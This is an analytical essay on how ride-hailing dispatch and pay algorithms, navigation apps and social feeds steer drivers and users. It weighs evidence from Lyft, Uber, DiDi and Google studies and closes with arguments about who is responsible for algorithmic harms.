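The simplest dispatch system would send each rider the nearest free car. Suppose driver A is two minutes from rider 1 and three from rider 2, while driver B is four minutes from rider 1 and nine from rider 2. If rider 1 asks first and gets the nearest car, A drives for two minutes and B then has to drive for nine to reach rider 2, a total of 11 minutes. If the system waits a few seconds and matches both riders together, it sends A to rider 2 and B to rider 1, a total of seven minutes. Neither driver learns about the other rider, so neither can see why they were given their trip.

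Lyft does this on a much larger scale, according to *A Better Match for Drivers and Riders* (2023) by Azagirre, Balwally and colleagues, nearly all of whom have worked at Lyft. Every few seconds the system collects the waiting requests and available drivers and scores each plausible pair. It then finds the set of pairs with the highest total score, using each driver and rider at most once. If the score rewards only short pickups, the result is the seven-minute answer in the example, but Lyft can build other aims into the score. Lyft also chooses how long to collect requests before matching them. A longer window produces better matches but leaves riders wondering whether anyone is coming.

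### What a car is worth in each zone

Every trip also moves a car, and a system based only on pickup times doesn't account for where the car ends up. Lyft's newer system therefore estimates the value of a free driver at each place and time, which is what an average driver there can expect to earn in the following hours. In Azagirre and colleagues' example, two drivers log on in Oakland at 7 a.m. One earns $300 and the other, who takes fewer trips or stops early, earns $150, so the value of a driver there at that hour is their average, $225.

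Leaving out cancellations and a discount for earnings that come later, the system scores a trip like this:

score = pay for the trip + value at the destination − value at the starting point

Suppose a driver is in a zone where the value is $70 and two riders are waiting nearby. One wants a $20 trip to a suburb where the value is $40, which scores −10. The other wants a $12 trip downtown, where the value is $75, which scores 17. If no other driver is free, the system offers this one the $12 trip. A driver who saw both requests might well choose the $20 one. But if the estimates are right, the driver can expect to make $87 in all by going downtown and only $60 by going to the suburb.

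The system continually updates its estimate of each place's value. Trips that pay well raise the value of the places where they start, and idle drivers lower it. On New Year's Eve in Miami, more people wanted rides and fewer drivers were working, and values rose above the previous week's.

Lyft's dispatch system aims to maximize the combined long-run earnings of all its drivers, so the match that is best for the total can be a poor one for the driver who gets it.

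Lyft tested the system in 2021 by switching it on and off for everyone in a region over about a month. Giving it to only half the drivers would have skewed the comparison, because both halves would have shared the same riders, and moving one half would have changed the trips available to the other. While the system was on, the share of requests for which Lyft found no driver fell by 13% and rider cancellations fell by 3%. Lyft estimated that the system would add more than $30 million a year in revenue and adopted it everywhere. Azagirre and colleagues say that drivers benefited too, but they list results for riders and revenue, not for drivers' hourly pay.

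The Chinese company DiDi also estimates the probability that each trip will go ahead. *Reinforcement Learning in the Wild* (Sadeghi Eshkevari, Tang and colleagues, 2022) reports that DiDi's system multiplies each pair's score by that probability and drops pairs that probably won't work out. A predicted refusal can therefore affect dispatch. If the predictions draw on a driver's own record, someone who often turns down distant pickups will get fewer offers of them.

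In DiDi's tests, the new system raised drivers' total income by 1.3%. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that gains of about one percent are typical because the older matching software was already good. The learned part of the system only estimates the value of each zone, and a conventional optimiser still picks the matches.

Zone values let an operator reposition drivers without telling them to go anywhere or paying them a bonus. Lyft can send a car downtown by giving it a passenger who is going there. Each driver sees only a series of trips, but together those trips move the fleet to where Lyft wants it. This takes time, and Azagirre and colleagues found that the market took two to three hours to settle after each switch.

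### Separating the fare from the driver's pay

When Uber started in Britain, it charged by time and distance and kept a fixed share of the fare, first 20% and later 25%. A surge multiplier of two doubled both the passenger's fare and the driver's pay. Drivers could work out what a trip would earn them, and Uber couldn't charge a passenger more without paying the driver more.

Uber's *Upcoming changes to the driver app* (2021) describes how the company stopped tying drivers' pay to the rider's price in California. Uber replaced the surge multiplier with a dollar amount, such as $3. Instead of taking a 25% fee, it kept whatever was left of the rider's price after paying the driver. In Uber's example of a 20-minute, 10-mile trip in San Francisco, the rider paid $19.10 under the old system, of which Uber kept $4.78 and the driver got $14.33, allowing for rounding. The driver still got $14.33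 under the new system. But if Uber charged a rider $25 for that trip, the driver would now get $14.33 plus any surge payment, instead of the $18.75 left after a 25% fee.

Uber then replaced published rates for drivers' pay with "Upfront Fares" in 24 American cities, according to The Markup's *Secretive Algorithm Will Now Determine Uber Driver Pay in Many Cities* (2022). Uber said it based each offer on factors including the trip's expected length, surge pricing and demand at the destination. It did not explain how destination demand affects pay, but the idea resembles Lyft's zone values, since a driver might accept less for a trip that ends where riders are waiting.

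This change helped drivers by showing them the fare and destination before they accepted a trip. Uber's spokesperson said that long trips would pay less and short ones should pay more. Sam Vance, a full-time driver in Columbus, Ohio, told The Markup that he got $90 for a five-hour round trip to Cleveland that would usually have paid at least $140 before the change.

London followed in 2023, and Uber has set fares and pay separately in France since November 2024, according to Entrevue's *Uber : sur une course facturée 30 euros, combien reste réellement au chauffeur ?* (2026). French industry agreements guarantee drivers at least €9 a trip, €30 per hour of activity (including the drive to the passenger) and €1 per kilometre.

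It is unclear how far Uber tailors pay to individual drivers. Amos Toh of Human Rights Watch told The Markup that an algorithm that tailors pay could learn the lowest rate a driver will take, but added that there was no evidence Uber was doing this. Binns and colleagues quote Uber's chief executive telling investors two years later that the company was focusing on "the right trip at the right price to the right driver". He mentioned targeting trips based on drivers' preferences and behaviour. His remarks are evidence that Uber wanted to match trips to individual drivers, but not that it pays less to drivers who have accepted low-paid trips before.

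### What makes drivers move or accept

The best-measured influence on drivers is the price map. *Surge Pricing Moves Uber's Driver-Partners* reports that, during an outage that hid Uber's map from some drivers, seeing it explained between 10% and 60% of drivers' decisions about where to position themselves. Even at 60%, many of those decisions had other causes. Seeing the map also increased drivers' revenue on surge-priced trips by up to 70%.

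The evidence on bonuses for completing a set number of trips is less direct. In 2021 Lyft gave Hector Castellanos, who drove for both Uber and Lyft in California, $180 for completing 90 rides, according to The Markup's *Uber and Lyft Experiment with Labor Practices Amid Driver Shortage* (2021). That averages $2 a ride, but if a driver who stops at 89 gets nothing, the last ride is worth $180 on top of its normal pay, which is a strong reason not to go home early. Gridwise (2026), a company that sells data on gig work, found that average bonus pay for American ride-hailing drivers rose from $239 in the last quarter of 2024 to $318 a year later. Companies probably wouldn't spend more on bonuses that didn't work, but the spending doesn't show how many extra trips drivers make because of them.

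California provides unusually good evidence about how trip information affects refusals. During a 2020 campaign over drivers' legal status, Uber began showing drivers there the fare, distance and destination before they accepted a trip, and letting them set their own surge multipliers. By the following spring, a third of its California drivers were refusing more than 80% of requests, Uber told the San Francisco Chronicle, according to FOX Business' *Uber considers ending fare-setting policy for California drivers*. Pickups took 56% longer. When a driver asked for more than the standard fare, 80% of riders turned it down and did not request another ride.

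Uber removed the multipliers. From May 2021 it also showed trip details only to drivers who had accepted at least five of their last ten requests, and a cancelled trip counted as a refusal. Castellanos told The Markup that the details now seemed useless, since he had to accept most rides to see them. Uber said that the rule improved pickup times but did not say by how much. A shortage of drivers after the pandemic may also have lengthened pickups, so choosier drivers may not account for the whole 56%. But Uber's figures suggest that drivers who can see trip details turn down many trips they would have accepted without them.

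Drivers also have little time to decide. Vance said he usually had a second or two to claim a trip that Uber was showing to several drivers at once, and that he had accepted the Cleveland trip in haste. In *The human price of dynamic pay*, a report for Britain's Trades Union Congress, Sharp describes a London driver, Mehmet, who dislikes having to decide within six seconds.

Mehmet also worries that the app will withhold work if he refuses too many jobs. That fear can change what drivers do even if Uber imposes no such penalty. At a workshop that Binns and colleagues held, one driver said he had turned down two trips, received no more offers and wondered whether the system was ignoring him. He decided he had better accept the next trip whether it suited him or not.

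Operators can also deactivate drivers, which means closing their accounts. Researchers have little data on how often the threat of deactivation leads drivers to accept trips they would otherwise refuse.

### A study of 1.5 million trips

Outsiders can rarely see what operators pay drivers across many trips, so Binns and colleagues relied on data protection law, which lets people request the records a company holds on them. Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that represents gig workers, obtained records volunteered by 258 British Uber drivers. They cover more than 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024, including trips before and after dynamic pricing reached London in February 2023 and the rest of the country by that summer.

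The fall in hourly pay depends heavily on whether the hours include waiting time, which the employment tribunal counted and Uber does not.

| Average hourly pay, adjusted for inflation, before costs | Year before | Year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All time logged in and available | £22.20 | £19.06 | −14% |
| Only driving to pickups and on trips | £37.01 | £35.91 | −3% |

Dividing the first row by the second suggests that drivers spent about 60% of their logged-in time on pickups and trips before the change and 53% after it. If the share had stayed at 60%, pay for all logged-in time would have fallen only to about £21.50. By this rough calculation, nearly four-fifths of the fall came from extra waiting. Binns and colleagues' separate figures are consistent with this: waiting time rose while time on pickups and trips stayed stable. The number of drivers competing for work may therefore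 affect hourly pay more than the formula that prices each trip. Drivers at the workshop similarly complained about new recruits.

Uber's median take rate rose from 25% to 29%, but the mean stayed at 25%, as Uber has said. The University of Oxford's press release about the study, *Uber's algorithmic pricing leaves drivers and passengers worse off* (2025), reports the rise without specifying that it refers to the median. Uber kept more than half of the fare on some trips and lost money on a few, because the driver's pay was higher than the passenger's fare.

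Uber can earn more from the same mean take rate if it keeps a larger share of expensive trips. Suppose two trips have fares of £10 and £30. A flat 25% rate gives Uber £10. If it instead keeps 10% of the cheap trip and 40% of the expensive one, the mean rate is still 25%, but Uber gets £13. Binns and colleagues found a pattern like this. After paying drivers, Uber kept an average of £8.47 per hour of driving from 2020 to early 2022, and £11.70 after it introduced dynamic pricing, a rise of 38%. They mention adjusting pay for inflation but not this figure, so inflation may account for part of the increase.

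The researchers looked at the 114 drivers who had records for the full year before and the full year after the change. These drivers' average hourly pay fell from £18.52 to £17.07, with 93 earning less and 21 earning more. The paper calls this a larger drop than the one among all drivers, but its figures show a fall of £1.45 for this group and £3.14 for all drivers. The two calculations may treat inflation differently. Drivers whose pay held up tended to accept slightly more of the trips they were offered. The system may favour drivers who accept more trips, or they may have spent less time waiting.

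Binns and colleagues also tested whether experience still helped drivers to predict their pay. They trained statistical models on one year's trips, using more than 60 facts about each trip, to predict pay in the next. A score of 1 is a perfect prediction, and 0 is no better than guessing the average. Trips from 2021 predicted pay in 2022 well, at 0.84, but trips from 2022 predicted pay in 2023 extremely badly, at −54. A year later the score rose to 0.89, which suggests that drivers could learn the new patterns in time.

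This is weaker evidence of a break than it looks, because a model trained on 2017 trips predicted 2023 pay quite well, at 0.79. If dynamic pricing had ended the old patterns, that model should have failed too. Uber also changed how it recorded fares in 2022, which may explain some of the apparent collapse.

The sample also has limits, as the researchers acknowledge. Britain has about 100,000 Uber drivers, and the 258 who handed over their records may have been unhappier with Uber than most. The researchers cannot separate the effect of dynamic pricing from that of other changes at the time, such as in passenger demand or the number of drivers. Worker Info Exchange, which helped to design the study, campaigns against dynamic pay and has since filed a collective action over it in Amsterdam for drivers in seven countries (Richardson, 2026, *Uber faces collective action over dynamic pay*).

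Uber said it did not recognise the figures. In a statement in TaxiPoint's *Uber rejects University of Oxford study* (2025), it said its British drivers had earned more than £1 billion between January and March 2025, up from the year before, and that it gives them a weekly summary of what they and Uber received. But total earnings can rise while each driver's hourly pay falls, if there are more drivers or trips. Uber could give a better answer by publishing hourly pay on both definitions, which it has the data to do.

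### The economists' case for surge pricing

Economists who defend surge pricing argue that without it, riders take all the nearby cars when demand is high, and the system has to send drivers to distant riders. If a trip lasts 15 minutes and the pickup takes five, a driver can complete three trips an hour. If the pickup takes 15 minutes, the driver can complete only two, just when riders most need cars. In *Surge Pricing Solves the Wild Goose Chase* (2018), Castillo, Knoepfle and Weyl argue that drivers then earn less and some leave, which makes the shortage worse. Higher prices prevent this by reducing demand. Castillo, Knoepfle and Weyl expect that a ban on surge pricing would lead operators to charge high prices all the time.

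In *Who Benefits From Surge Pricing?*, Castillo (2025) used Uber's data for spring 2017 to model its Houston market and compare surge pricing with a single price level that Uber would set itself. He estimated that for every $100 riders spend, surge pricing makes them $3.57 better off, while drivers lose 98 cents and Uber's current profits fall by 50 cents. Riders at all income levels benefit. Drivers who work long hours lose most, especially women.

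During the outage, drivers who could see Uber's map earned more on surge-priced trips than drivers who couldn't, but part of that gain may have been an advantage over colleagues. Once every driver has the map, they compete for the same high-priced trips. The higher earnings may therefore be consistent with the finding that drivers lose from surge pricing.

Castillo's results are good evidence that surge pricing helps riders, but they provide little evidence about the newer pay systems, because his data predate them. An operator could raise fares at busy times and still give drivers a fixed share, as Uber did for years, so the benefits of surge pricing aren't a reason to separate drivers' pay from fares.

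Flexible hours are a further benefit. Chen, Chevalier and colleagues (2019), in *The Value of Flexible Work*, used data on when Uber drivers worked to estimate the lowest pay each would accept in a given hour. A parent might accept low pay while the children are at school but want far more to drive at dinner time. The researchers estimated that drivers' gains above that minimum were more than twice what they would have been in less flexible jobs. If drivers had to work fixed schedules at the going rate, they would cut their hours by more than two-thirds. Uber supplied the data and employed one of the researchers, but Chen and colleagues say it could review the paper only to protect confidential information.

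Mehmet would probably dispute how much this freedom is worth. He told Sharp that he makes no money unless he works when demand is high, and compared himself to a restaurant that could open at night but has to open when people want to eat. This does limit his flexibility, though most self-employed people face the same limit. A stronger objection is that drivers could keep their flexible hours under a fixed and published rate of pay, as they did before 2023. Chen and colleagues' work supports flexible schedules but does not show that drivers benefit from unpredictable pay.

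### Pay in the United States

American reports from 2025 and 2026 cover different years and measure pay differently. NELP's *Unpacking Uber & Lyft's Take Rates* (2025), a brief from a workers' rights group, reports that average weekly earnings fell from $531 in 2023 to $513 in 2024 for Uber drivers, and from $370 to $318 for Lyft drivers. Weekly earnings would also fall if drivers worked fewer hours.

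More recent figures from Gridwise show drivers' hourly pay rising, but more slowly than Uber and Lyft's revenue from each trip. Between December 2024 and December 2025, gross hourly pay rose by 4.1%, while fares rose by 9.6% and platform fees per trip by 33.2%. Gridwise's *Inside the Q2 2026 Rideshare Economy* (2026) reports gross hourly pay of $24.41 in the second quarter of 2026, up 7.3% from a year earlier. The pay figures are before drivers' costs, and drivers who use Gridwise's app may not be typical.

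Estimates of the take rate vary much more. The highest come from a June 2026 report by Len Sherman of Columbia Business School, described in Jalopnik's *Uber's Rising Rideshare Fares Aren't Helping Its Drivers* (2026). His data cover about 50,000 trips but only three drivers, in Dallas, Miami and Tampa, according to Feedbagel's *Uber's take rate exceeds 50% in some cities, driver study finds*. Uber replied that its average take rate was 21% in the third quarter of 2025. Yet it had reported a global average of 29.3% for the second quarter of 2023, according to *Uncovering Disparities in Rideshare Drivers Earning and Work Patterns* (2025).

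Different definitions of the take rate probably explain some of the gap. In the fares Sherman examined, nearly 20% went to a charge for commercial insurance and operating expenses. The take rate is much higher if that charge counts as part of Uber's share rather than as a cost of the trip, though the driver gets the same amount either way.

Drivers find it hard to tell how much the platform keeps. *FairFare* (2025), by Calacci, Rao and colleagues, describes a tool that collects American drivers' trip records for labour organisers. Participants guessed that the platform kept 55% of fares. It actually kept 33%, still well above the 21% they considered fair. Secrecy can therefore hurt the operator too, because drivers may overestimate its share.

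### What drivers still decide

An operator cannot make drivers log on, and it cannot easily run a service if many of them refuse its offers. In California, Uber gave drivers the information they needed to be selective about offers. About a year later it changed its app because drivers had forced it to respond, but it alone decided what to change.

A single refusal has much less effect. Khurram, another London driver in Sharp's report, accepts nearly every job because he thinks someone else will take it if he doesn't. He now works 12 hours a day instead of ten to make up for lower pay. Uber didn't set those hours, and he is free to stop after ten, but his choice depends on what Uber pays him. His power to refuse jobs also depends on how many other drivers are waiting, which Uber can influence by recruiting more.

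Operators therefore direct individual trips quite closely, since they choose which trip to offer, what it pays and what the driver is told about it. They only partly influence where drivers go, as the outage study found. The evidence that they influence working hours is weaker still and comes largely from drivers' own accounts.

Operators also get results they didn't want. When Uber gave drivers more choice, pickups in California took 56% longer, which the company surely did not intend. An early version of Lyft's new matching system overlooked some complications of the real market and recommended poor matches in many cases.

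It is harder to tell whether Uber intended the extra waiting in Britain. Idle drivers shorten passengers' waits and cost Uber nothing, so the company has little reason to reduce their number even if it never planned the increase. Uber's larger cut of expensive fares looks more deliberate, because Uber wrote the formula and can see what it keeps from every trip. To judge the waiting, it would help to know how many drivers Uber admitted to the app in 2023 and how it expected them to affect other drivers' hours. Finding out would take Uber's own records, because the volunteers' records don't include this information.

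## Do navigation apps decide where traffic goes?

Motorists are freer to ignore the app than ride-hailing drivers, because they lose no work by doing so. But Google Maps has more than two billion users a month, according to unwire.hk's *Google Maps 刻意令 2% 司機繞路 實測證實少量分流可緩解擁堵* (2026), and many of them want to cross the same city at the same hour. The fastest route for one driver may stop being the fastest once the app has suggested it to a few thousand others.

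### How an app picks a route

A navigation app stores the road network as a graph, with junctions as points and stretches of road as links between them. Each link has a weight, usually the time it takes to drive along it. The software searches for the route with the lowest total weight (Contropiano, *Google Maps peggiora il traffico?*, 2026).

A basic route search starts at the driver's position and keeps extending the quickest partial route it has found until it reaches the destination. Waze uses a faster method called A\*, according to Matthieu Casanova, a volunteer editor of its map quoted in AlgorithmWatch's *Automated navigation systems are still wreaking havoc on small towns’ streets*. A\* adds an estimate of the remaining travel time to each partial route, so it checks fewer roads that lead the wrong way. The calculation also uses road classes assigned by volunteers, from freeways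 down to ordinary streets, but Casanova said it doesn't use speed limits. Drivers doing 130 km/h on a French motorway sometimes saw their estimated arrival get later, because Waze's estimate was based on a speed above the legal limit.

Navigation apps update their estimates of travel time with live data from drivers' phones, and may offer a new route if delays ahead would make the trip much longer, according to *Simulating the Impact of Dynamic Rerouting on Metropolitan-Scale Traffic Systems* (2022). Suppose the main road takes 20 minutes and a road through a village takes 24. If an accident adds six minutes to the main road, the app starts sending drivers through the village. Their cars slow traffic on the village road, and the app stops diverting drivers once both routes take the same time.

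Tens of thousands of ride-hailing drivers in a single city may also get directions from the same routing app, according to *Spatio-temporal Road Charge*, a policy brief from the University of California Institute of Transportation Studies. Drivers who know their pay for a trip in advance have a good reason to follow the app, since a quicker trip leaves more time for the next one.

### How a new road can slow everyone down

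When every driver takes the fastest route available, known as selfish routing, traffic tends towards an equilibrium in which no driver can save time by switching routes. This equilibrium can be worse for everyone than a plan that some drivers would want to break. The German mathematician Dietrich Braess published the best-known example in 1968.

Suppose 4,000 drivers travel from a suburb to a city every morning by one of two routes. The northern route starts with a narrow road that takes one minute for every 100 cars on it, then follows a wide road that takes 45 minutes regardless of traffic. The southern route has the same two kinds of road in reverse order. The drivers split evenly, so each narrow road carries 2,000 cars and takes 20 minutes. Every trip takes 20 + 45 = 65 minutes, and no driver can save time by switching routes.

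The city then builds a link from the end of the northern narrow road to the start of the southern one, so short that it takes no time to cross. A driver can now use both narrow roads and avoid the wide ones. The first to try it gets to work in about 40 minutes, and the others follow. Once all 4,000 do this, each narrow road takes 40 minutes and every trip takes 80. A driver who went back to one of the wide roads would spend 45 minutes on it instead of 40 on the narrow one, making the trip 85 minutes. No driver can save time by switching back alone, so every trip remains 15 minutes longer than before the city built the link.

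An app can have a similar effect without a new road. A shortcut down a side street may have done little harm when only residents knew about it, but it works like the new link once the app shows it to every commuter.

The computer scientists Tim Roughgarden and Éva Tardos proved that if each road's travel time rises in a straight line with the number of cars, the average trip under selfish routing takes at most 4/3 as long as under the best plan. The best plan for Braess's commuters averages 64.7 minutes, so their 80-minute trips take about 1.24 times as long. Real roads slow down much more sharply when nearly full, so the ratio can exceed 4/3.

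### What simulations have found

Most of the evidence that apps cause such losses comes from models. In 2019 Théophile Cabannes and colleagues found in a toy network that navigation apps could increase travel times for all drivers. AlgorithmWatch describes a 2018 study from the University of California, Berkeley, in which having just 20% of drivers follow an app around a jam was enough to create new jams on the alternative routes and further along the main road.

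A simulation published in 2024 modelled traffic in a district of Fremont, California, on either side of Interstate 680. It included about 130,000 vehicles between 2 and 8 pm, 62,000 of which were passing through. The researchers checked the model against traffic detectors, then raised the share of drivers who could change route mid-trip from 0 to 100% in steps of 10. Delays and queues were shortest when 30 to 60% of drivers could reroute, and traffic was worst when none could or when at least 90% could.

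The researchers also treated congestion like an infection that spreads from road to road, and divided the rate at which it spread by the rate at which it cleared. They estimated that this ratio was lowest when 40% of drivers could change route, about 1.34 when half could, and 1.45 when all could.

However, even the drivers who couldn't change route set off on selfishly chosen routes, because the researchers took those routes from an equilibrium calculation. The simulation is therefore evidence about the effect of changing routes in response to live traffic, but weaker evidence about what happens when people who used to drive by habit start using an app.

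Cornacchia, Pedreschi and colleagues (2024), in *The traffic concentration effects of urban navigation services*, came closer to testing that. They simulated the morning peak in Florence, Milan and Rome using routes requested from Google Maps, TomTom, Bing Maps and Mapbox. Cars without an app took roughly the fastest route, with random errors to imitate drivers' incomplete knowledge of the roads. When every car followed an app, the traffic used 4 to 7% fewer stretches of road in Milan and 10 to 14% fewer in the other two cities.

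The effect on emissions depended on the city. In heavy traffic in Milan, Google Maps and TomTom cut average carbon dioxide emissions per car by 19 to 22% when everyone used them. In Rome, Google Maps cut emissions most when 40% of cars followed it, and with enough users it raised them 2.2% above the level with no app. Contropiano reports that this was probably because the apps sent extra cars to Rome's ring road when it was already full. Even TomTom's eco-routing, which takes fuel use into account, followed much the same pattern as the other services.

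In all three cities, the apps moved traffic towards motorways and other main roads. In Florence, these roads' share of emissions doubled from 18% to 36%. This seems to contradict the complaint that apps fill side streets, but Cornacchia and colleagues requested routes for future dates, so the services relied on typical traffic rather than the day's jams. The simulated drivers also weren't rerouted mid-trip around blocked roads. Apps may well concentrate traffic on the main roads on an ordinary morning and push it onto local streets when those roads jam.

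The people who live along the busier roads are worse off in either case. Luca Pappalardo, one of the Italian researchers, told Contropiano that city-centre residents tend to have higher incomes than people near the main roads, so the apps seem to favour the wealthier group. He called this plausible but unproven.

Detours can also help residents. *Who Breathes the Detour?* (2026) simulates traffic fumes in the Swiss village of Schattdorf. When 5% of vehicles could reroute in each six-minute interval, nitrogen dioxide around people's homes fell, and higher shares made no further difference. This result comes from one run in one village, which the researchers chose for its several parallel streets. Many villages have only one main road, so rerouting could do little for them.

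### What towns have seen and tried

Tremuson, a town of fewer than 2,200 people in western France, lies near an expressway that is often congested. Its mayor, Yves Orgebin, told AlgorithmWatch that navigation apps send cars and lorries through the centre as soon as the expressway slows down, and sometimes when it is hardly busy. His predecessor had the road repaired, added traffic-calming measures and threatened to ban heavy lorries, but the through traffic kept coming. The mayor's office tried without success to contact some of the app companies.

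A mayor can see that there are more cars but not how many drivers are following an app. Antoine Courmont, a sociologist who studies the subject, pointed out that people took shortcuts long before they had navigation apps. Tremuson's account fits how the software works, but showing how much of the traffic an app causes would require traffic counts from before and after it stopped suggesting the road.

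Rungis, a town near Paris with a huge wholesale food market, came closer to such a test. Its mayor complained to Christophe Lautier, a volunteer who manages relations with Waze's French users, about a crossroads that jammed every morning. They looked at the map and found that its road classes did not account for a new bypass. Six months after they began working together, some residents and shopkeepers thought traffic had improved, and others had noticed no change.

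Towns can also change the roads themselves. According to RedState's *Google Maps Sent Drivers the Long Way on Purpose, Without Their Consent* (2026), some American cities have closed streets to drivers who don't live there, and Los Angeles made steep, narrow Baxter Street one-way after apps turned it into a shortcut. A closure or a ban on turning removes a connection from the app's graph if someone updates the map. French towns more often lower the speed limit from 50 to 30 km/h, install chicanes or restrict heavy vehicles. Lautier said that Waze's algorithm eventually detects when speeds on a road fall and stops favoring it. If Casanova is right that Waze uses actual speeds, a lower limit will have this effect only if drivers obey it, whereas a chicane will work because it forces them to slow down.

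These measures also inconvenience residents, who have to drive through the same chicanes, and Courmont said some towns worry about pushing the traffic into the next one. Waze has a data-sharing programme for local authorities, but a Rungis councillor said a town of 5,600 people rarely has the staff to make full use of it. Governments have begun to step in, France with a national database of roads unsuitable for diverted traffic and California with a study of the apps' effects, due by 2029, according to El Comercio's *California pone en la mira a Google Maps, Waze y otras apps*.

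A few people sent Waze false reports to keep traffic off their streets, with little success. Accurate map edits and changes to the road itself are slower but probably last longer.

### Google moves some of the traffic

The best field evidence comes from Google. *The power of collaboration* (Arora and Kreidieh, 2026) describes how, for six months, the company changed the routes that Google Maps suggested in ten large American cities. Its researchers chose about 100 often-congested road segments in each city and raised the penalty that the software assigned to them, so that it was more likely to suggest similar roads with about the same travel time.

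Suppose the usual route takes 20 minutes and another takes 20.5 minutes. If the software adds a one-minute penalty to the usual route, that route counts as 21 minutes, so the software suggests the other one. It can divert drivers this way without forbidding the usual road or mentioning the congestion there.

Google switched the penalties on and off for whole cities on alternate days, much as Lyft did to test its matching system. The penalties altered the suggested route for under 2% of trips. Speeds on the chosen segments rose by a median of about 2%, and in Los Angeles by about 4.6%. Across all the affected roads, including those that received the diverted cars, the median rise was about 0.35%, or 0.5% at the busiest times. In San Francisco, Google moved some drivers from Highway 101 to Interstate 280, and those who stayed on 101 saved 30 seconds or more, according to unwire.hk. The diverted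 routes took about 30 seconds longer on average than the fastest ones.

These gains are small, but they came from changing very few trips. They are good evidence that an operator can move traffic off roads it selects, and that Google's normal routing leaves some congestion it could avoid. The experiment doesn't show whether cities would be better or worse off without navigation apps, because Google Maps was giving directions on every day of it. Cornacchia and colleagues report that Google had earlier simulated Salt Lake City and estimated that its routing cut travel times by an average of 6.5%.

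Outsiders can't fully check the field results. The peer-reviewed journal *Nature Cities* published the study, but RedState, a conservative opinion site, notes that every author works or used to work for Google Research and that the trip data are confidential. An independent team with access to a city's own traffic detectors could at least test whether speeds rose on the days Google said they did.

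Google's influence is also limited because faster roads attract more drivers, who fill them up again. Better software can't remove this limit. Alexandre Bayen, a Berkeley professor who worked on the study, said the team deliberately kept the changes small to avoid tempting many more people to drive, according to unwire.hk.

### Who steers

In this experiment, one company raised the penalty its software gave to certain roads, and cars left them. That is hard to reconcile with Dyson's remark that traffic has no central model except itself. But the experiment was unusual. Arora and Kreidieh write that none of the leading navigation products yet optimises routes for a whole network. Normally the software answers one request at a time, and if a thousand of the routes it suggests fill a village with cars, probably nobody at Google chose that village or knew about it beforehand.

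Cornacchia and colleagues found that competition between apps spreads drivers out only a little, since the routes that different services suggested for the same trips overlapped by 76% on average. When they simulated cities where drivers used a mixture of services, the results were similar to those with a single service. The companies can send people the same way without coordinating, because they look for the fastest route on the same roads.

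Drivers can ignore route advice, and they do so more often when it doesn't serve them. Van Essen and colleagues observed in 2020 that 88% of drivers complied when advised to take their usual route, but only 31% did when advised to take a detour for the benefit of others. An operator therefore has much more influence when its aims match the driver's than when they differ, at least if the driver can tell.

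### Could one app route for the common good?

Bayen has long wanted apps to deliberately spread drivers across different routes. Madrigal (2018), in *The Perfect Selfishness of Mapping Apps*, thought it would be hard to win support for this, because rival companies would have to cooperate. A single dominant app would not need rivals to cooperate, but it would have to calculate how much each driver delays the others.

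This calculation is easy in Braess's example. When 2,250 cars use a narrow road, each driver spends 22.5 minutes on it and adds a hundredth of a minute to every other driver's trip, for another 22.5 minutes in total. Together these make 45 minutes, the same as on a wide road, so software that counted both would send no more cars to the narrow one. The calculation is much harder on real roads. The University of Minnesota Center for Transportation Studies' *Real-time marginal cost estimation for eco-routing navigation guidance* describes predicting these effects on other drivers as the main challenge, since an app would have to do it realistically and fast enough to be useful.

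The resulting plan would send 500 of the 4,000 commuters across the link and split the rest between the two old routes. The 500 would get to work in 45 minutes and the other 3,500 in 67.5, for an average of 64.7. Everyone would have a shorter trip than in the 80-minute equilibrium. But each of the 3,500 could save more than 20 minutes by crossing the link too, and the company behind a rival app would have a strong incentive to tell them. If enough of them switched, everyone would be back at 80 minutes.

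The dominant app could give each driver the fast route one day in eight. That would be fair to people who commute every day and keep using the app, but not to someone who makes the trip once. The city could instead close the link, so that everyone's trip would take 65 minutes. That is only about 20 seconds longer than the average trip under the ideal plan, and drivers wouldn't have to trust an app.

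The sacrifice in Google's experiment was far smaller, about half a minute for each diverted driver, which most could hardly have noticed. Many people would probably accept that in exchange for faster traffic on other days. RedState objected that Google hadn't asked them. Google also did not say whether it had told the city governments, according to unwire.hk. The Estonian commentator Kristjan Port, in *Google'i eksperiment kasvatas suurlinnades liikluskiirust paar protsenti*, observes that people who turn on navigation already let the app make the small decisions about their route. That is true, but they normally expect it to look for their fastest way.

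Asking drivers for permission would make the method more legitimate but might make it less effective. Google could test this by offering a setting that lets it add up to a minute to drivers' trips, and publishing how many leave it on. Not every driver would have to take part, since changing under 2% of trips was enough to have an effect. If too few volunteered, someone could pay them. *Congestion Reduction via Personalized Incentives* (Ghafelebashi, Razaviyayn and Dessouky, 2022) proposes an algorithm that offers drivers individual rewards for taking other routes, and reports that it reduced congestion by up to 11% in experiments.

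Even if drivers were willing to cooperate, someone would have to decide what the app should count as the common good. In its experiment, Google aimed to relieve congested roads and chose detours on similar types of road, which should have kept most of the traffic out of small streets. An app that minimised total travel time without that restriction might send cars past a school to save a few hundred commuters ten seconds each. Residents, who are affected whether or not they use the app, would want it to count noise and safety. Ricardo Olea, a traffic engineer for San Francisco, told reporters that the way to reduce congestion and pollution is to have fewer vehicles on the road, according to unwire.hk. A routing app can't do much about that, because people usually open it after they have decided to drive.

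## Who answers for the effects of feeds

A feed can do harm that nobody intended. When Facebook gave extra weight to comments and emoji reactions, employees chose the weights, managers approved them, publishers wrote articles to attract those responses, and users wrote the angry comments. Each group could say, fairly truthfully, that the result was mostly other people's doing.

The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands in a 1980 article about public officials. He argued that so many people contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard even in principle to say who is morally responsible for the outcome. Holding the person at the top responsible for everything blames leaders for things they could not have known about, while blaming the whole organisation ignores what each person did. Thompson preferred to ask whether each person's action, or failure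 to act, contributed to the outcome, and whether that person was ignorant or under compulsion.

By this test, a Facebook manager who kept the weight on angry reactions after the 2019 analysis is more responsible than the employee who warned about it beforehand. Outsiders can make that comparison only because someone leaked the documents.

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias described a different difficulty, which he called the responsibility gap. People are normally responsible for what a machine does because they control it. If a machine keeps learning while in use, its maker and operator may both be unable to predict its behaviour, and Matthias argued that neither then has enough control to deserve blame. This gap could exist even if one engineer had built the whole system.

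Feeds fit Matthias's description only in part. An operator may not know in advance how a new model will affect its users, but it can measure the effects afterwards and change a weight. The law also has ways to deal with unintended harm. A drug company, for example, has to test its drugs for side effects and keep monitoring them once they are on sale, and good intentions don't excuse a failure to do so.

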